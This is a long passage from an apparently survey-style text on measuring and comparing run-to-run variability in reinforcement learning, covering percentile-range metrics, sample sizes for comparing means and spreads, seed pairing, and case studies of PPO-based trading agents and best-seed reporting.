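Tanaka and Mahmood's June 2026 study shows how often the problems with the SD arise in practice. They scored each PPO and SAC run by its average episodic return over all of training, then applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data could plausibly come from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the distributions passed. With 100 runs, the test can detect fairly mild departures from normality, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the SD is useless, but many of the distributions were clearly lopsided or had two peaks.

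On the pendulum task, about 30% of PPO runs failed and scored close to 0. The band of one standard deviation around the mean excluded all of these runs, much as in the example with ten invented scores.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a percentile range expressed as a share of the scoring scale:

IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

The ten invented scores have an IPR-90 of 82%. Tanaka and Mahmood chose the central 90% because it is wide enough to include fairly rare failures but not so wide that a single extreme run determines the result. They also considered tolerance intervals but judged them needlessly hard to interpret.

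On 48 of the tasks, scores run from 0 to 1,000 by design. On the other 11, the study sets the range by the highest and lowest scores in any of its experiments, so adding another algorithm could change the IPR-90 of the existing ones even if their runs stayed the same.

Tanaka and Mahmood also tested TD-MPC and its successor, TD-MPC2, on the 48 tasks with a fixed scale. These algorithms learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and use it to plan a few steps ahead.

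| Algorithm | Training steps | IPR-90, whole of training | IPR-90, last 100,000 steps | Tasks where the 95th percentile run scored below 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% | 26 |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% | 24 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 19 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 17 |

The IPR-90 figures are averages over 21 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood excluded the other 27 because at least one algorithm failed on them almost every time, and a method that always fails has hardly any spread. TD-MPC is the steadiest of the four on tasks that all of them can learn, but on 17 of the 48 tasks even its good runs scored below 200. Because consistent failure can also narrow the spread, Tanaka and Mahmood reported the change in the median alongside the change in IPR-90 when they tested whether normalising the networks narrows it.

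Averaging over all of training combines how good a run becomes with how early it gets there, so two runs that end equally good count as different if one learned later. The column for the last 100,000 steps largely removes this effect. PPO and SAC look even less consistent on that measure, and the order of the four algorithms stays the same.

Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. Rainbow scored far higher, with its 5th percentile run averaging 49% of the scoring scale and DQN's 95th percentile run averaging 28%. Their IPR-90s were similar, at 14% for Rainbow and 17% for DQN, and Tanaka and Mahmood conclude that Rainbow raises performance without solving the problem of variation. But relative to the average median score, Rainbow's spread is much smaller, at about 25% compared with 75% for DQN.

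Their supervised comparison covered three networks, each trained 100 times: one to recognise handwritten digits, one to classify small photographs and one to detect objects. Tanaka and Mahmood adopt its maximum variation of 5% as a rule of thumb for what is acceptable. Even TD-MPC varies by more than twice that. The 5% describes three well-established tasks, though, and has no special meaning for a particular use. The choice of score mattered here too, because the accuracy curves almost coincided while some of the loss curves varied noticeably.

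Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the choice of 90% has no theoretical basis, that relying on their statistics alone can mislead, and that the 5th and 95th percentiles are inaccurate when there are few runs. The inaccuracy with few runs makes the method hard to use for large language models, where one run can be very expensive. They still prefer it to the SD with as few as five runs because it reflects the observed scores more faithfully.

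IPR-90, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, is a reasonable description of five runs but a poor guide to the next one. For normally distributed scores, IPR-90 computed from five runs by the usual interpolation averages only about 63% of its true value. With ten runs, it averages 79%. Rare failures are even harder to capture. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs failed badly on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, so a set of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing no failures. In that case, no statistic computed from the ten runs could reveal the failures, though a tolerance interval would at least make it clear that the results were inconclusive.

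### Learning curves with shaded bands

Papers usually plot the mean score over training, with a shaded band of one standard deviation or one standard error around it. Tanaka and Mahmood object that this can show a learning curve that no agent had. Suppose half the runs jump from 0 to 100 early in training and the other half jump late. The mean rises to 50, stays there until the late jumps, and then rises to 100, although no run ever scores 50. In their pendulum task, neither the mean nor the edges of the band matched any actual run.

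One proposal is to draw all the curves faintly and highlight three real runs, those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of overall performance. Patterson and colleagues had earlier made a similar suggestion for the median run. On Mountain Car, the median run's curve was much more jagged than the mean curve, because averaging 50 runs cancels out most of the ups and downs in individual runs.

### When to divide by the mean

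An SD of 50 points is large if scores are around 100 but trivial if they are around 10,000. Chan and colleagues note that variability tends to grow with performance, so they divide their metrics by the range over which an algorithm improves, or by its median score if that range is unavailable. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also scales its measure of sensitivity to settings, which is how much performance an algorithm loses when it must use one configuration for every task. It does so because an absolute loss makes low-scoring algorithms look better. On continuous control tasks, dividing by peak performance gives relative losses of 18% for SAC and 38% for PPO.

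Dividing by the mean makes sense when scores are always positive, zero means that the agent achieved nothing, and the mean is well away from zero. Without a natural zero, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of where to put it. If a designer added 100 points to each of the ten invented scores, the agents and the gaps between their scores would stay the same, but the coefficient of variation would drop from 62% to 23%. Subtracting 55 points instead would raise it to 738%.

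Trading scores do have a natural zero, the line between profit and loss, but their averages are often near or below it. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* reports two Sharpe ratios for its PPO-based method, +1.33 and −3.06. Their mean is −0.87 and their SD is 3.1, which gives a coefficient of variation of −359%. A negative spread is meaningless, and dropping the minus sign can still make comparisons misleading. Suppose one configuration has an average financial return of +1% with an SD of 5 percentage points, and another averages −40% with an SD of 10. Ignoring signs, their coefficients of variation are 500% and 25%. The second configuration looks twenty times steadier, although its SD is twice as large and it loses an average of 40%.

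IPR-90 avoids dividing by the mean, but it needs a lowest and a highest score to set its scale, and financial returns have no natural maximum. Using the observed extremes would make the scale depend on luck. For example, one of Lin and colleagues' agents gained 2,222%. On a scale that included it, the 50-point gap between the median agent and the buy-and-hold portfolio would take up only about 2% of the range. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* reduces the effect of a single lucky run by pooling all the methods in the study and setting the top of the scale at the 95th percentile.

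For trading agents tested on the same window, the simplest approach is to leave the spread unnormalised. The SD and the 5th to 95th percentile range can be reported in percentage points of financial return, or in units of the Sharpe ratio, next to the median and the share of runs that did worse than buying and holding. Comparing windows with very different volatility requires a common scale. Dividing by the volatility of the buy-and-hold portfolio in each window would be safer than dividing by the agents' mean return, because that volatility is always positive and does not depend on how well the agents did.

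## How many runs are needed to show that one method is steadier than another?

If scores follow a normal distribution, about 17 runs of each method are enough to detect that one has half the standard deviation (SD) of the other. Detecting a 20% reduction in SD takes about 160 runs of each. Five runs of each are enough only if the SDs differ by roughly threefold or more.

### Comparing two averages

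A significance test can report a difference that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. If both methods have the same SD, the number of runs needed per method is

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The difference is the smallest gap between the methods' true averages that the researcher wants to detect. The constants z_a = 1.96, for a two-sided 5% test, and z_b = 0.84, for 80% power, come from the normal curve and add up to 2.8. With an SD of 5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes n = 2 × 2.8² × 25 ÷ 4 = 98 runs per method. Detecting a gain of 3 points takes 44 runs per method, and a gain of 5 points takes 16.

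Verma (2026) does this calculation for language models in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma's runs had an SD of about 5 points, so detecting a 2-point gain would take about a hundred runs per method. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in the field, which often rest on one to three runs, would not meet this standard.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, demonstrated a false positive with real agents. They compared two sets of five HalfCheetah runs, both from the same algorithm (DDPG, the predecessor of TD3). Using Welch's t-test, which allows the two SDs to differ, they found a significant difference in means (p = 0.031).

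Henderson and colleagues split ten TRPO runs into two groups and showed that a test can find a difference between groups of runs from the same algorithm. Colas and colleagues estimated how often such false positives occur by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With small groups, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing scores from the sample, gave them about 10% of the time. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

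The SD in the formula usually comes from a pilot study, and a small pilot can give a misleading SD. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, a study needs 17 runs per method, but a researcher whose pilot SD was 40% too low would plan only 7. With normally distributed scores, about one five-run pilot in six underestimates the SD by at least that much. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the formula gives. The difference between methods seen in a pilot is also unreliable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends planning around the smallest improvement the researcher would care about.

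Rank tests such as the Mann–Whitney test use only the order of the scores, so they don't assume a normal distribution, but they can miss real differences when there are few runs. With three runs per method, p can't fall below 0.10 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant advantage for its method, Simple-PAT, in a noisy task with five seeds, but found one with fifteen. In a simulation based on the original scores, the test detected a 1.5-fold difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

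Averages are especially unstable when runs either succeed or fail. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms. One of these algorithms averaged −178.6 on Mountain Car over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Each run either solved the task at about −130 or failed at −200, and two of the first three had failed. If 20% of runs fail, about one in ten sets of three runs will contain two or more failures.

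Ten runs of each algorithm were still enough to show a large improvement there, since the new algorithm succeeded in eight and the standard one in none (p = 0.0007 by Fisher's exact test, which compares such counts). *RLDISCOVER* also retested algorithms it had picked as the best of many candidates. On seven of nine tasks, the new score was lower than the score that led to the algorithm's selection. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh runs after selection.

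### Pooling scores from many tasks

A benchmark with many tasks can give useful results with fewer runs per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. They then drew smaller sets of these runs to see what a researcher with less computing power would have found.

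Papers on this benchmark usually averaged each game's scores over a few runs, mostly three or five, and reported the median across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reasonably precise median required 50 to 100 runs. Establishing a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and establishing a 10% improvement took 100.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean (IQM) instead of the mean or median. To compute it, researchers pool the scores from all runs and games, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Each score is on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. The IQM is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores and more precise than the median.

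A stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the IQM. With ten runs per game, it works as follows.

1. For each game, draw ten scores at random from its ten runs, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the IQM of all 260 drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

"Stratified" means that each game's scores are resampled separately, so every game keeps the same weight. In Agarwal and colleagues' checks, these intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. This is compatible with Colas and colleagues' warning about the bootstrap, because that warning concerned a single task, while ten runs per game here give 260 scores in total.

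Many published improvements looked doubtful under this kind of analysis. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how likely a run of the newer method was to beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. Several claimed improvements had a probability of 50–70%, and one, UCB-DrAC over PLR, had 40–50%. A probability of 60% can reflect a real but small advantage, so these figures don't show that all the claims were false.

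The IQM is a poor choice for judging steadiness because it can discard failed runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to individual tasks, dropping the two best and two worst of nine runs. Dropping the same number from the ten invented scores used earlier (4, 6, 10, 78, 80, 82, 83, 84, 86, 87) gives an IQM of 69.5. If the run that scored 10 had scored 79, the IQM would be 81, even though two of the ten runs would still have failed.

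### Comparing two spreads

Suppose a configuration's scores are normally distributed with true SD σ, and n runs give a measured SD of s. Then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, this quantity lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of samples. Solving for σ gives a 95% interval from

s × √(4 ÷ 11.14) = 0.60s to s × √(4 ÷ 0.484) = 2.87s

A measured SD of 10 points is therefore compatible with a true SD anywhere from 6 to 29 points.

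The standard test for comparing two spreads, the F test, divides one squared SD by the other. With five runs per method, this ratio must exceed 9.6 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, so one SD must be more than 3.1 times the other.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for one SD | SD ratio needed for significance | Power if the true SD is halved | Power if it is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
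| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 × s | 3.1 | 21% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 × s | 2.0 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 × s | 1.6 | 84% | 15% |
| 40 | 0.82 to 1.28 × s | 1.4 | 99% | 28% |
| 160 | 0.90 to 1.12 × s | 1.2 | over 99% | 80% |

There is also a simple approximation for the number of runs. The natural logarithm of the ratio between two measured SDs varies from experiment to experiment with an SD of about 1/√(n − 1), so

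n ≈ 1 + (z_a + z_b)² ÷ (ln ratio)²

To detect a halving of the SD, the ratio is 2 and n ≈ 1 + 7.84 ÷ 0.48, or about 17 runs per method. (The approximation slightly underestimates n for small samples, and an exact calculation gives 18 or 19.) To detect a 20% cut in the SD, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 and n is about 160. By comparison, 16 runs per method are enough to detect a difference in averages of one SD.

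With few runs, a significant result also exaggerates the effect. If a method halves the SD, a comparison with five runs per method reaches significance only when the measured ratio of the SDs exceeds 3.1, which is more than 50% above the true ratio of 2. The claim that DeepScalper, a trading agent, has lower variance rests on five runs.

Verma's guide makes a similar claim about language models trained with weights stored in a 4-bit format, NF4, instead of the usual 16-bit format. With four seeds per format, scores on a 30-question mathematics test had an SD of 2.9 points for the 4-bit models and 8.5 points for the 16-bit models. Verma concludes that lower variance can reduce the number of runs needed for a comparison from 56 to about 7. But with four runs per method, the ratio of the SDs would have to exceed 3.9 to be significant, and it was only 2.9 (p ≈ 0.11). Verma's results table also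 lists an SD for the base model before this training, when seeds could only have affected how it sampled its answers. If the trained models' seeds also affected only sampling, the SDs measure noise in testing, not variation between training runs.

Pooling tasks also helps when comparing spreads. If a change cuts the SD by about 20% on every task, averaging the log ratio of the two methods' SDs over 20 tasks would give 80% power with about ten runs per method on each task. This doesn't reduce the total number of runs, but a benchmark study may need to run all the tasks anyway. Testing the 20 tasks separately at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average even if the change had no effect. Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for multiple tests, such as 5% divided by the number of tests.

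### Tests for lopsided scores

The F test depends heavily on scores being normally distributed, and many reinforcement learning scores are not. Suppose two identical methods each fail in 5% of runs, scoring 5, and otherwise score around 80 with an SD of 2. With ten runs each, there is a 48% chance that only one set contains any failures. One failure raises a set's SD to about 24, so the F test would find a significant difference almost half the time instead of the intended 5%.

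The Brown–Forsythe test is less likely to give a misleading result. It measures how far each run lies from the median of its own method, then tests whether the average distance differs between methods. In the example with one failure, the failure raises its method's average distance but also makes that average very uncertain, so the result is not significant. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this test to compare variance between 600 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The same calculation works with methods in place of questions and runs in place of attempts.

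The ten invented scores from the previous section show how much the choice of test matters. Suppose a second method scores 70, 72, 74 and so on up to 88.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| SD | 36.9 | 6.1 |
| Average distance from the median | 24.4 | 5.0 |

The F test gives p ≈ 0.00001, while the Brown–Forsythe test gives p ≈ 0.09. The second result is more sensible, because the whole difference in spread comes from one method having three failed runs and the other having none.

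Permutation and bootstrap tests can use any measure of spread, including the 5th to 95th percentile range. A permutation test subtracts each method's median from its scores, shuffles the method labels many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ in spread at least as much as the real ones. A bootstrap resamples each method's runs with replacement and gives a confidence interval for the ratio of the two spreads. Neither test can account for failures that did not occur in the sampled runs.

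When runs clearly split into successes and failures, comparing failure rates is simpler, but it also takes many runs. Showing a drop in failures from 30% to 15% with 80% power takes about 120 runs per method, and showing a drop from 10% to 5% takes over 400. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates that even if all 50 seeds succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends down to 92.9%. For ten successes in ten runs, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 72%.

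Comparing averages and comparing spreads can lead to different conclusions. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, retrained an agent that generates attack code to find weaknesses in websites. The original version represented some different pieces of code as the same state, and the revised version kept them distinct. Over 20 runs each, the original found 75.2% of the weaknesses (95% interval 59.4 to 90.9) and the revised version found 85.3% (76.7 to 94.0).

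McFadden and colleagues describe the higher average as a significant improvement. But their intervals imply SDs of about 34 and 18 points, so the difference in averages has a p-value of about 0.25. An F test on the SDs gives a p-value of about 0.01, so there is stronger evidence that the revised version is steadier than there is that its average is higher. The F test result is provisional, because the scores can't exceed 100% and are probably skewed. A Brown–Forsythe test on the individual runs would be more reliable.

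### Small samples in practice

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested how much using more seeds improves precision. CRAX is a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, in which agents must earn rewards while keeping a separate safety measure, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks and measured the 95% confidence interval around the average final score. On average, the interval was ±90% of the score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

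On two tasks, moving a robot arm to a target and pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs agreed by chance, which a reader could not have known from those runs alone. Such agreement is likely when runs fail only occasionally. If one run in ten fails, three runs will include no failures 73% of the time.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the interval was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. That may be enough to distinguish methods that differ greatly, but an interval of ±22% or ±30% is too wide to detect a difference of 10%. Comparing the methods' spreads would take the larger numbers of runs calculated above.

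Many applied studies don't examine variance at all. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, published from 2018 to 2025. They found that 38 (58%) didn't discuss multiple runs or variance, 6 (9%) covered it partially, and 22 (33%) reported multiple runs with an adequate analysis. Two reviewers assessed each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The sample favoured highly cited papers and those from leading venues, and the results may not apply to other fields.

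McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Five runs are enough to show that results vary, but 20 is a more realistic minimum for claiming that one method is steadier than another, and even 20 is enough only if the difference is about twofold or more.

### When sharing seeds helps

Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by using the same seeds for both methods and comparing the scores in pairs. If seed 7 creates an unusually easy environment for both methods, subtracting one score from the other removes that effect. With n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

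(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ n

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two SDs and ρ is the correlation between the methods' scores across seeds. If the SDs are equal, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. The earlier example of a 2-point gain with an SD of 5 points would need about 49 runs per method instead of 98 if ρ were 0.5, and about 10 if it were 0.9.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 in an economic simulation. A simulated government learned tax policies for 100 households, with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Sharma ran both versions on the same 22 seeds. When the government trained to raise output and reduce inequality, the paired analysis put the change in the Gini coefficient of wealth (a measure of inequality) between −0.052 and −0.027. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097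 to +0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that each seed tended to lead both versions to a similar tax system, so adding a basic income made only a local difference.

Such high correlations are unlikely to be typical. In Nagarajan and colleagues' DQN experiments, sharing an exploration seed helped little once the agents' experiences had diverged. If two algorithms use random numbers in a different order or have networks of different sizes, the same seed also doesn't give them comparable starting points. Pairing is most promising when the seed fixes something that stays the same throughout training, such as the layout of a maze, or when the two methods differ by one small change.

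If ρ is zero, pairing does not reduce the variance, and a paired t-test is slightly less sensitive than an unpaired one. With five runs per method, the paired test needs a t-value of 2.78 for significance, while the unpaired test needs 2.31. If ρ is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise. A pilot study can estimate the correlation, but only roughly. With ten pairs, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from −0.2 to 0.9.

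Paired scores also need a suitable test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, uses an exact permutation test on up to 32 shared seeds. The test calculates the difference between the two scores for each seed, then considers every way of reversing the signs of these differences. It assumes that the two scores in a pair would be interchangeable if the methods were equivalent, which requires more than equal averages.

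Sharing seeds between methods is different from using one standard set of seeds in every study. Agarwal and colleagues reject a standard set as a solution because it can favour some algorithms and does not show how a method would perform with other seeds.

Pairing helps less when comparing spreads than when comparing averages. For normally distributed scores, it multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1 − ρ² instead of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 20% cut in the SD would still take about 120 runs per method. Paired spreads also need a different test, the Pitman–Morgan test. It computes the sum and difference of the two scores in each pair, then checks whether the sums and differences are correlated, which they are only if the two SDs differ.

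## How much do trading agents vary from one run to the next?

The spread between runs depends heavily on how researchers test the agents. In one study, a PPO-based stock picker called AlphaGen had Sharpe ratios from −3.06 to +1.33 across three seeds. In another, the standard deviation of its Sharpe ratio across five seeds was only 0.13. The length of the test and the type of portfolio can explain much of this difference. When the spread is wide, reporting only the best run can give an impressive but meaningless result.

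### One hundred agents and 103 Taiwanese stocks

The most detailed evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained 100 PPO agents with identical settings. Every day, an agent sees 70 features of each of 103 Taiwanese stocks over the previous 20 days and gives each stock a weight. The simulator keeps the 15 largest weights, scales them up to 100% and invests all the money accordingly. It charges 0.15% of the value of every purchase and every sale. The daily reward is

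15 × [log(1 + agent's return after costs) − log(1 + average return of all 103 stocks)]

Nothing the agent does affects the average, so subtracting it does not change which policy is best.

The agents trained on prices from 2016 to 2021. During training, Lin and colleagues repeatedly scored each agent on data from 2022, 2023 and 2024, and used these validation scores to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to test. The test period ran from 2 January 2025 to 9 July 2026 and included 345 scored trading days.

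| Strategy | Total return after costs (median for groups) | Number ahead of buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|
| Buy equal amounts of all 103 stocks and hold | 240.1% | – |
| 100 PPO agents | 189.7% | 29 of 100 |
| 200 random portfolios | 189.1% | 23 of 200 |
| Momentum rule | 308.4% | 1 of 1 |
| 32 agents that imitate the momentum rule | 341.3% | 25 of 32 |

Each random portfolio held 15 stocks and swapped them for a new random set every 9.5 days on average, so it traded about as much as the agents did. Except for two agents that gained 1,128% and 2,222%, the agents' returns covered roughly the same range as those of the random portfolios. A randomly chosen agent beat a randomly chosen portfolio 51% of the time (95% interval 44% to 59%). These results don't clearly show that training taught the agents to pick stocks, although a modest advantage would also fit the data.

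However, 29% of the agents beat buy-and-hold, compared with 11.5% of the random portfolios, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p < 0.001). Since the medians are almost equal, the agents' returns must be more spread out at the top. Lin and colleagues' rank test could easily miss this because it mainly detects whether one group tends to score higher. The agents' returns may vary more because a random portfolio goes through about 36 different selections during the test period, which averages out much of its luck. An agent that keeps a core of stocks and trades the rest would average out less.

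The 29 winners also held more of the same stocks. On an average day, two winners shared 3.8 of their 15 stocks, compared with 2.9 for agents grouped at random. This overlap may not mean that the winners had learned something useful, because when Lin and colleagues ran the networks with their original, untrained weights on earlier years, the lucky winners among them also held similar stocks.

Trading costs explain part of the shortfall. They lowered the median agent's return by about 29 percentage points, and without them 39 of the 100 agents would have beaten buy-and-hold. The number that beat buy-and-hold also varied with the test window. Using the weights from the end of training, it was 42 in 2022, 21 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 18 in the main test window.

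Percentage points exaggerate differences when the whole market rises this much. The median agent finished 50 percentage points behind buy-and-hold, but that left it with 15% less money at the end, a shortfall of about 0.05% a day. The two extreme agents alone raise the mean return of the 100 agents by about 30 points, so the median is a better summary.

### Five runs with the same seed

Lin and colleagues also trained the same configuration five times with the same seed on the same device. Returns on the test window ranged from 83.1 percentage points below the passive benchmark to 306.7 points above it. The best run ended with about two and a half times as much money as the worst. Validation scores ranged from −5.1% to +33.5%.

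They attribute the differences between runs to the order of arithmetic on the GPU, because the seed controlled every other source of randomness and the starting weights were identical. They suggest the 15-stock limit amplifies rounding errors because a tiny change in a score can decide which stock takes fifteenth place. They have not tested this explanation.

By their calculation, the five runs covered 70% of the test range of all 100 agents. That figure must exclude the two extreme agents, because including them would bring it below 20%. Still, 70% is more than the 46% or so that five runs would cover on average if scores were normally distributed and the seed had no influence. These results show no sign that fixing the seed narrowed the spread, though five repeats of one seed can't rule out a small effect.

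Similar agents can also earn very different returns. In 14 pairs of imitation agents that started from the same weights, the two agents had an average of 13.7 of their 15 stocks in common, yet their returns differed by up to 311 points. In a portfolio this small, one or two stocks, or the amounts invested in them, can evidently change the return a lot. A wide spread in returns therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agents learned very different policies.

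### Agents that copied a simple rule

To test whether the network could do better, Lin and colleagues trained it with supervised learning to imitate a momentum rule that holds the 15 stocks with the highest returns over the previous 60 days. The agents copied the rule only partly, holding between 7.4 and 10.1 of its 15 stocks on an average day.

The imitation agents varied widely. Twenty-five of the 32 beat buy-and-hold, with gains of 252% to 719%. Across all 32, annualised Sharpe ratios ranged from 1.22 to 3.31, compared with 2.53 for the rule they imitated. If the Sharpe ratios are roughly normal, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.5. Maximum drawdowns ranged from 27% to 39%. One pair of runs with the same seed ended on opposite sides of buy-and-hold, at 183% and 281%.

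Imitation raised the typical return but did not make returns consistent from one run to the next. Lin and colleagues chose the rule knowing that it had worked in this window, so the high returns are not evidence of a good trading strategy. If its trades happened one day later, the rule would gain 215%, less than buy-and-hold.

Lin and colleagues then trained eight of the imitation agents further with PPO. The agents' median return fell from 387% to 199%, and the number that beat buy-and-hold fell from seven to three. The network could represent a profitable policy, but PPO training did not preserve it. The researchers conclude that the likely problem is how PPO optimises the reward, not the size of the network.

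### Why one study finds a large spread and another a small one

AlphaGen uses PPO to write formulas that predict stock returns from prices and trading volumes. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* used it as the main baseline for Agora and trained it with three seeds. Two seeds gave ratios of +1.33 and −3.06, and the reported mean of −0.755 implies that the third gave about −0.54. *AlphaSAGE* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained AlphaGen with five seeds and found far more consistent results.

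| | *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3 | 5 |
| Stocks | CSI 1000 (smaller Chinese companies) | CSI 300 (large Chinese companies) |
| Test window | 91 trading days in 2026 | 2022 to 2024 |
| Portfolio | buys the top tenth, bets against the bottom tenth | buys the top fifth each day and holds for 20 days |
| SD of forecast accuracy | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Mean Sharpe ratio | −0.76 | 0.84 |
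| SD of Sharpe ratio | 2.2 | 0.13 |

If scores are normally distributed, an SD of 2.2 from three runs is compatible with a true SD of about 1.1 to 14, and an SD of 0.13 from five runs is compatible with a true SD of about 0.08 to 0.36. These ranges don't overlap, so small samples alone can't explain the difference.

The table measures forecast accuracy with the information coefficient, the correlation between a day's forecasts and the returns that follow. The SD of this coefficient was less than twice as large in the first study as in the second, while the SD of the Sharpe ratio was 17 times as large. The formulas seem to have been about equally consistent in the two studies, so most of the extra spread in the Sharpe ratio probably arose when the researchers turned forecasts into portfolios and tested them.

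The length of the test has a large effect on how much Sharpe ratios vary. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a formula for the error in an estimated Sharpe ratio. For a strategy with no skill, the annualised estimate has an SD of about 1/√y after y years of data. A test of 91 trading days lasts 0.36 years, so the SD is about 1.7. Three unrelated portfolios with no skill could easily produce Sharpe ratios as far apart as AlphaGen's.

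The portfolios also matter, because runs that hold similar stocks share most of their luck. If the daily returns of different runs have a correlation of ρ, the SD that chance creates between their Sharpe ratios is approximately

√((1 − ρ) ÷ y)

Chen and colleagues' portfolios each held a large share of the same 300 stocks and rose and fell with the market. If we assume a correlation of 0.95 between their returns, the formula gives an SD of 0.13 for three years of data, the same as the measured SD. The correlation is probably much lower in the other study, because betting against some stocks while buying others removes most of the shared market movement. A difference in testing alone could therefore produce both results.

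A small spread on one test window doesn't show that the agents will do equally well in the next, because they may all have benefited from the same market rise.

Studies should also be compared with care because the choice of checkpoint can shift results by a large amount in either direction. In Lin and colleagues' study, using the final weights instead of the checkpoint with the best validation scores lowered the PPO agents' median return by 46 points and the number of winners from 29 to 18. For the imitation agents, the final weights did better, with 31 winners out of 32 instead of 25. These figures don't show whether the choice of checkpoint also changes the spread between runs.

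Other five-seed studies also give mixed results. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) reports a small SD of total return for an agent trading one US index fund. *AEL* (2026) tests trading agents built on language models, which learn from experience differently from PPO. One of them, ExpeL, had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.76, but one seed scored +4.58 and the other four averaged −0.20. Another agent, HyperAgent, had a small spread because it had fallen back on weighting every asset equally.

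Five runs are also too few to show how extreme the results can get. Only two of Lin and colleagues' 100 agents gained more than 1,000%, so a random sample of five has a 90% chance of including neither.

### What happens when researchers report the best seed

The best of several runs usually scores well above the average, even if the runs differ only by luck. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is as follows.

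| Number of runs | Expected height of the best run above the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 SD |
| 3 | 0.85 SD |
| 5 | 1.16 SD |
| 10 | 1.54 SD |
| 20 | 1.87 SD |
| 100 | 2.51 SD |

Reporting only the best of ten runs inflates results more when the runs vary more. With an SD of 0.13, it would raise a Sharpe ratio by about 0.2. AlphaGen's Sharpe ratio has a mean of −0.755 and an SD of 2.2, so the best of ten runs would be expected to reach about +2.6. AlphaGen would then appear to beat Agora's +1.87, even though it loses money on average. In Lin and colleagues' study, 29% of agents beat buy-and-hold, so the best of ten would beat it 97% of the time (1 − 0.71¹⁰).

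Researchers can report a lucky seed without searching for one. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* used seed 42, which gave AlphaGen its +1.33, for its main comparison and added two more seeds later. Deliberate seed searches, such as those Islam and colleagues described, make the problem worse.

Chen and colleagues introduced AlphaSAGE, which also generates formulas but samples a varied set of good ones instead of searching for the single best. Their results show how the figures in a paper's main table can differ from an average over seeds.

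| Method | Sharpe ratio in main table | Mean over five seeds | SD over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSAGE | 1.71 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| AlphaForge | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
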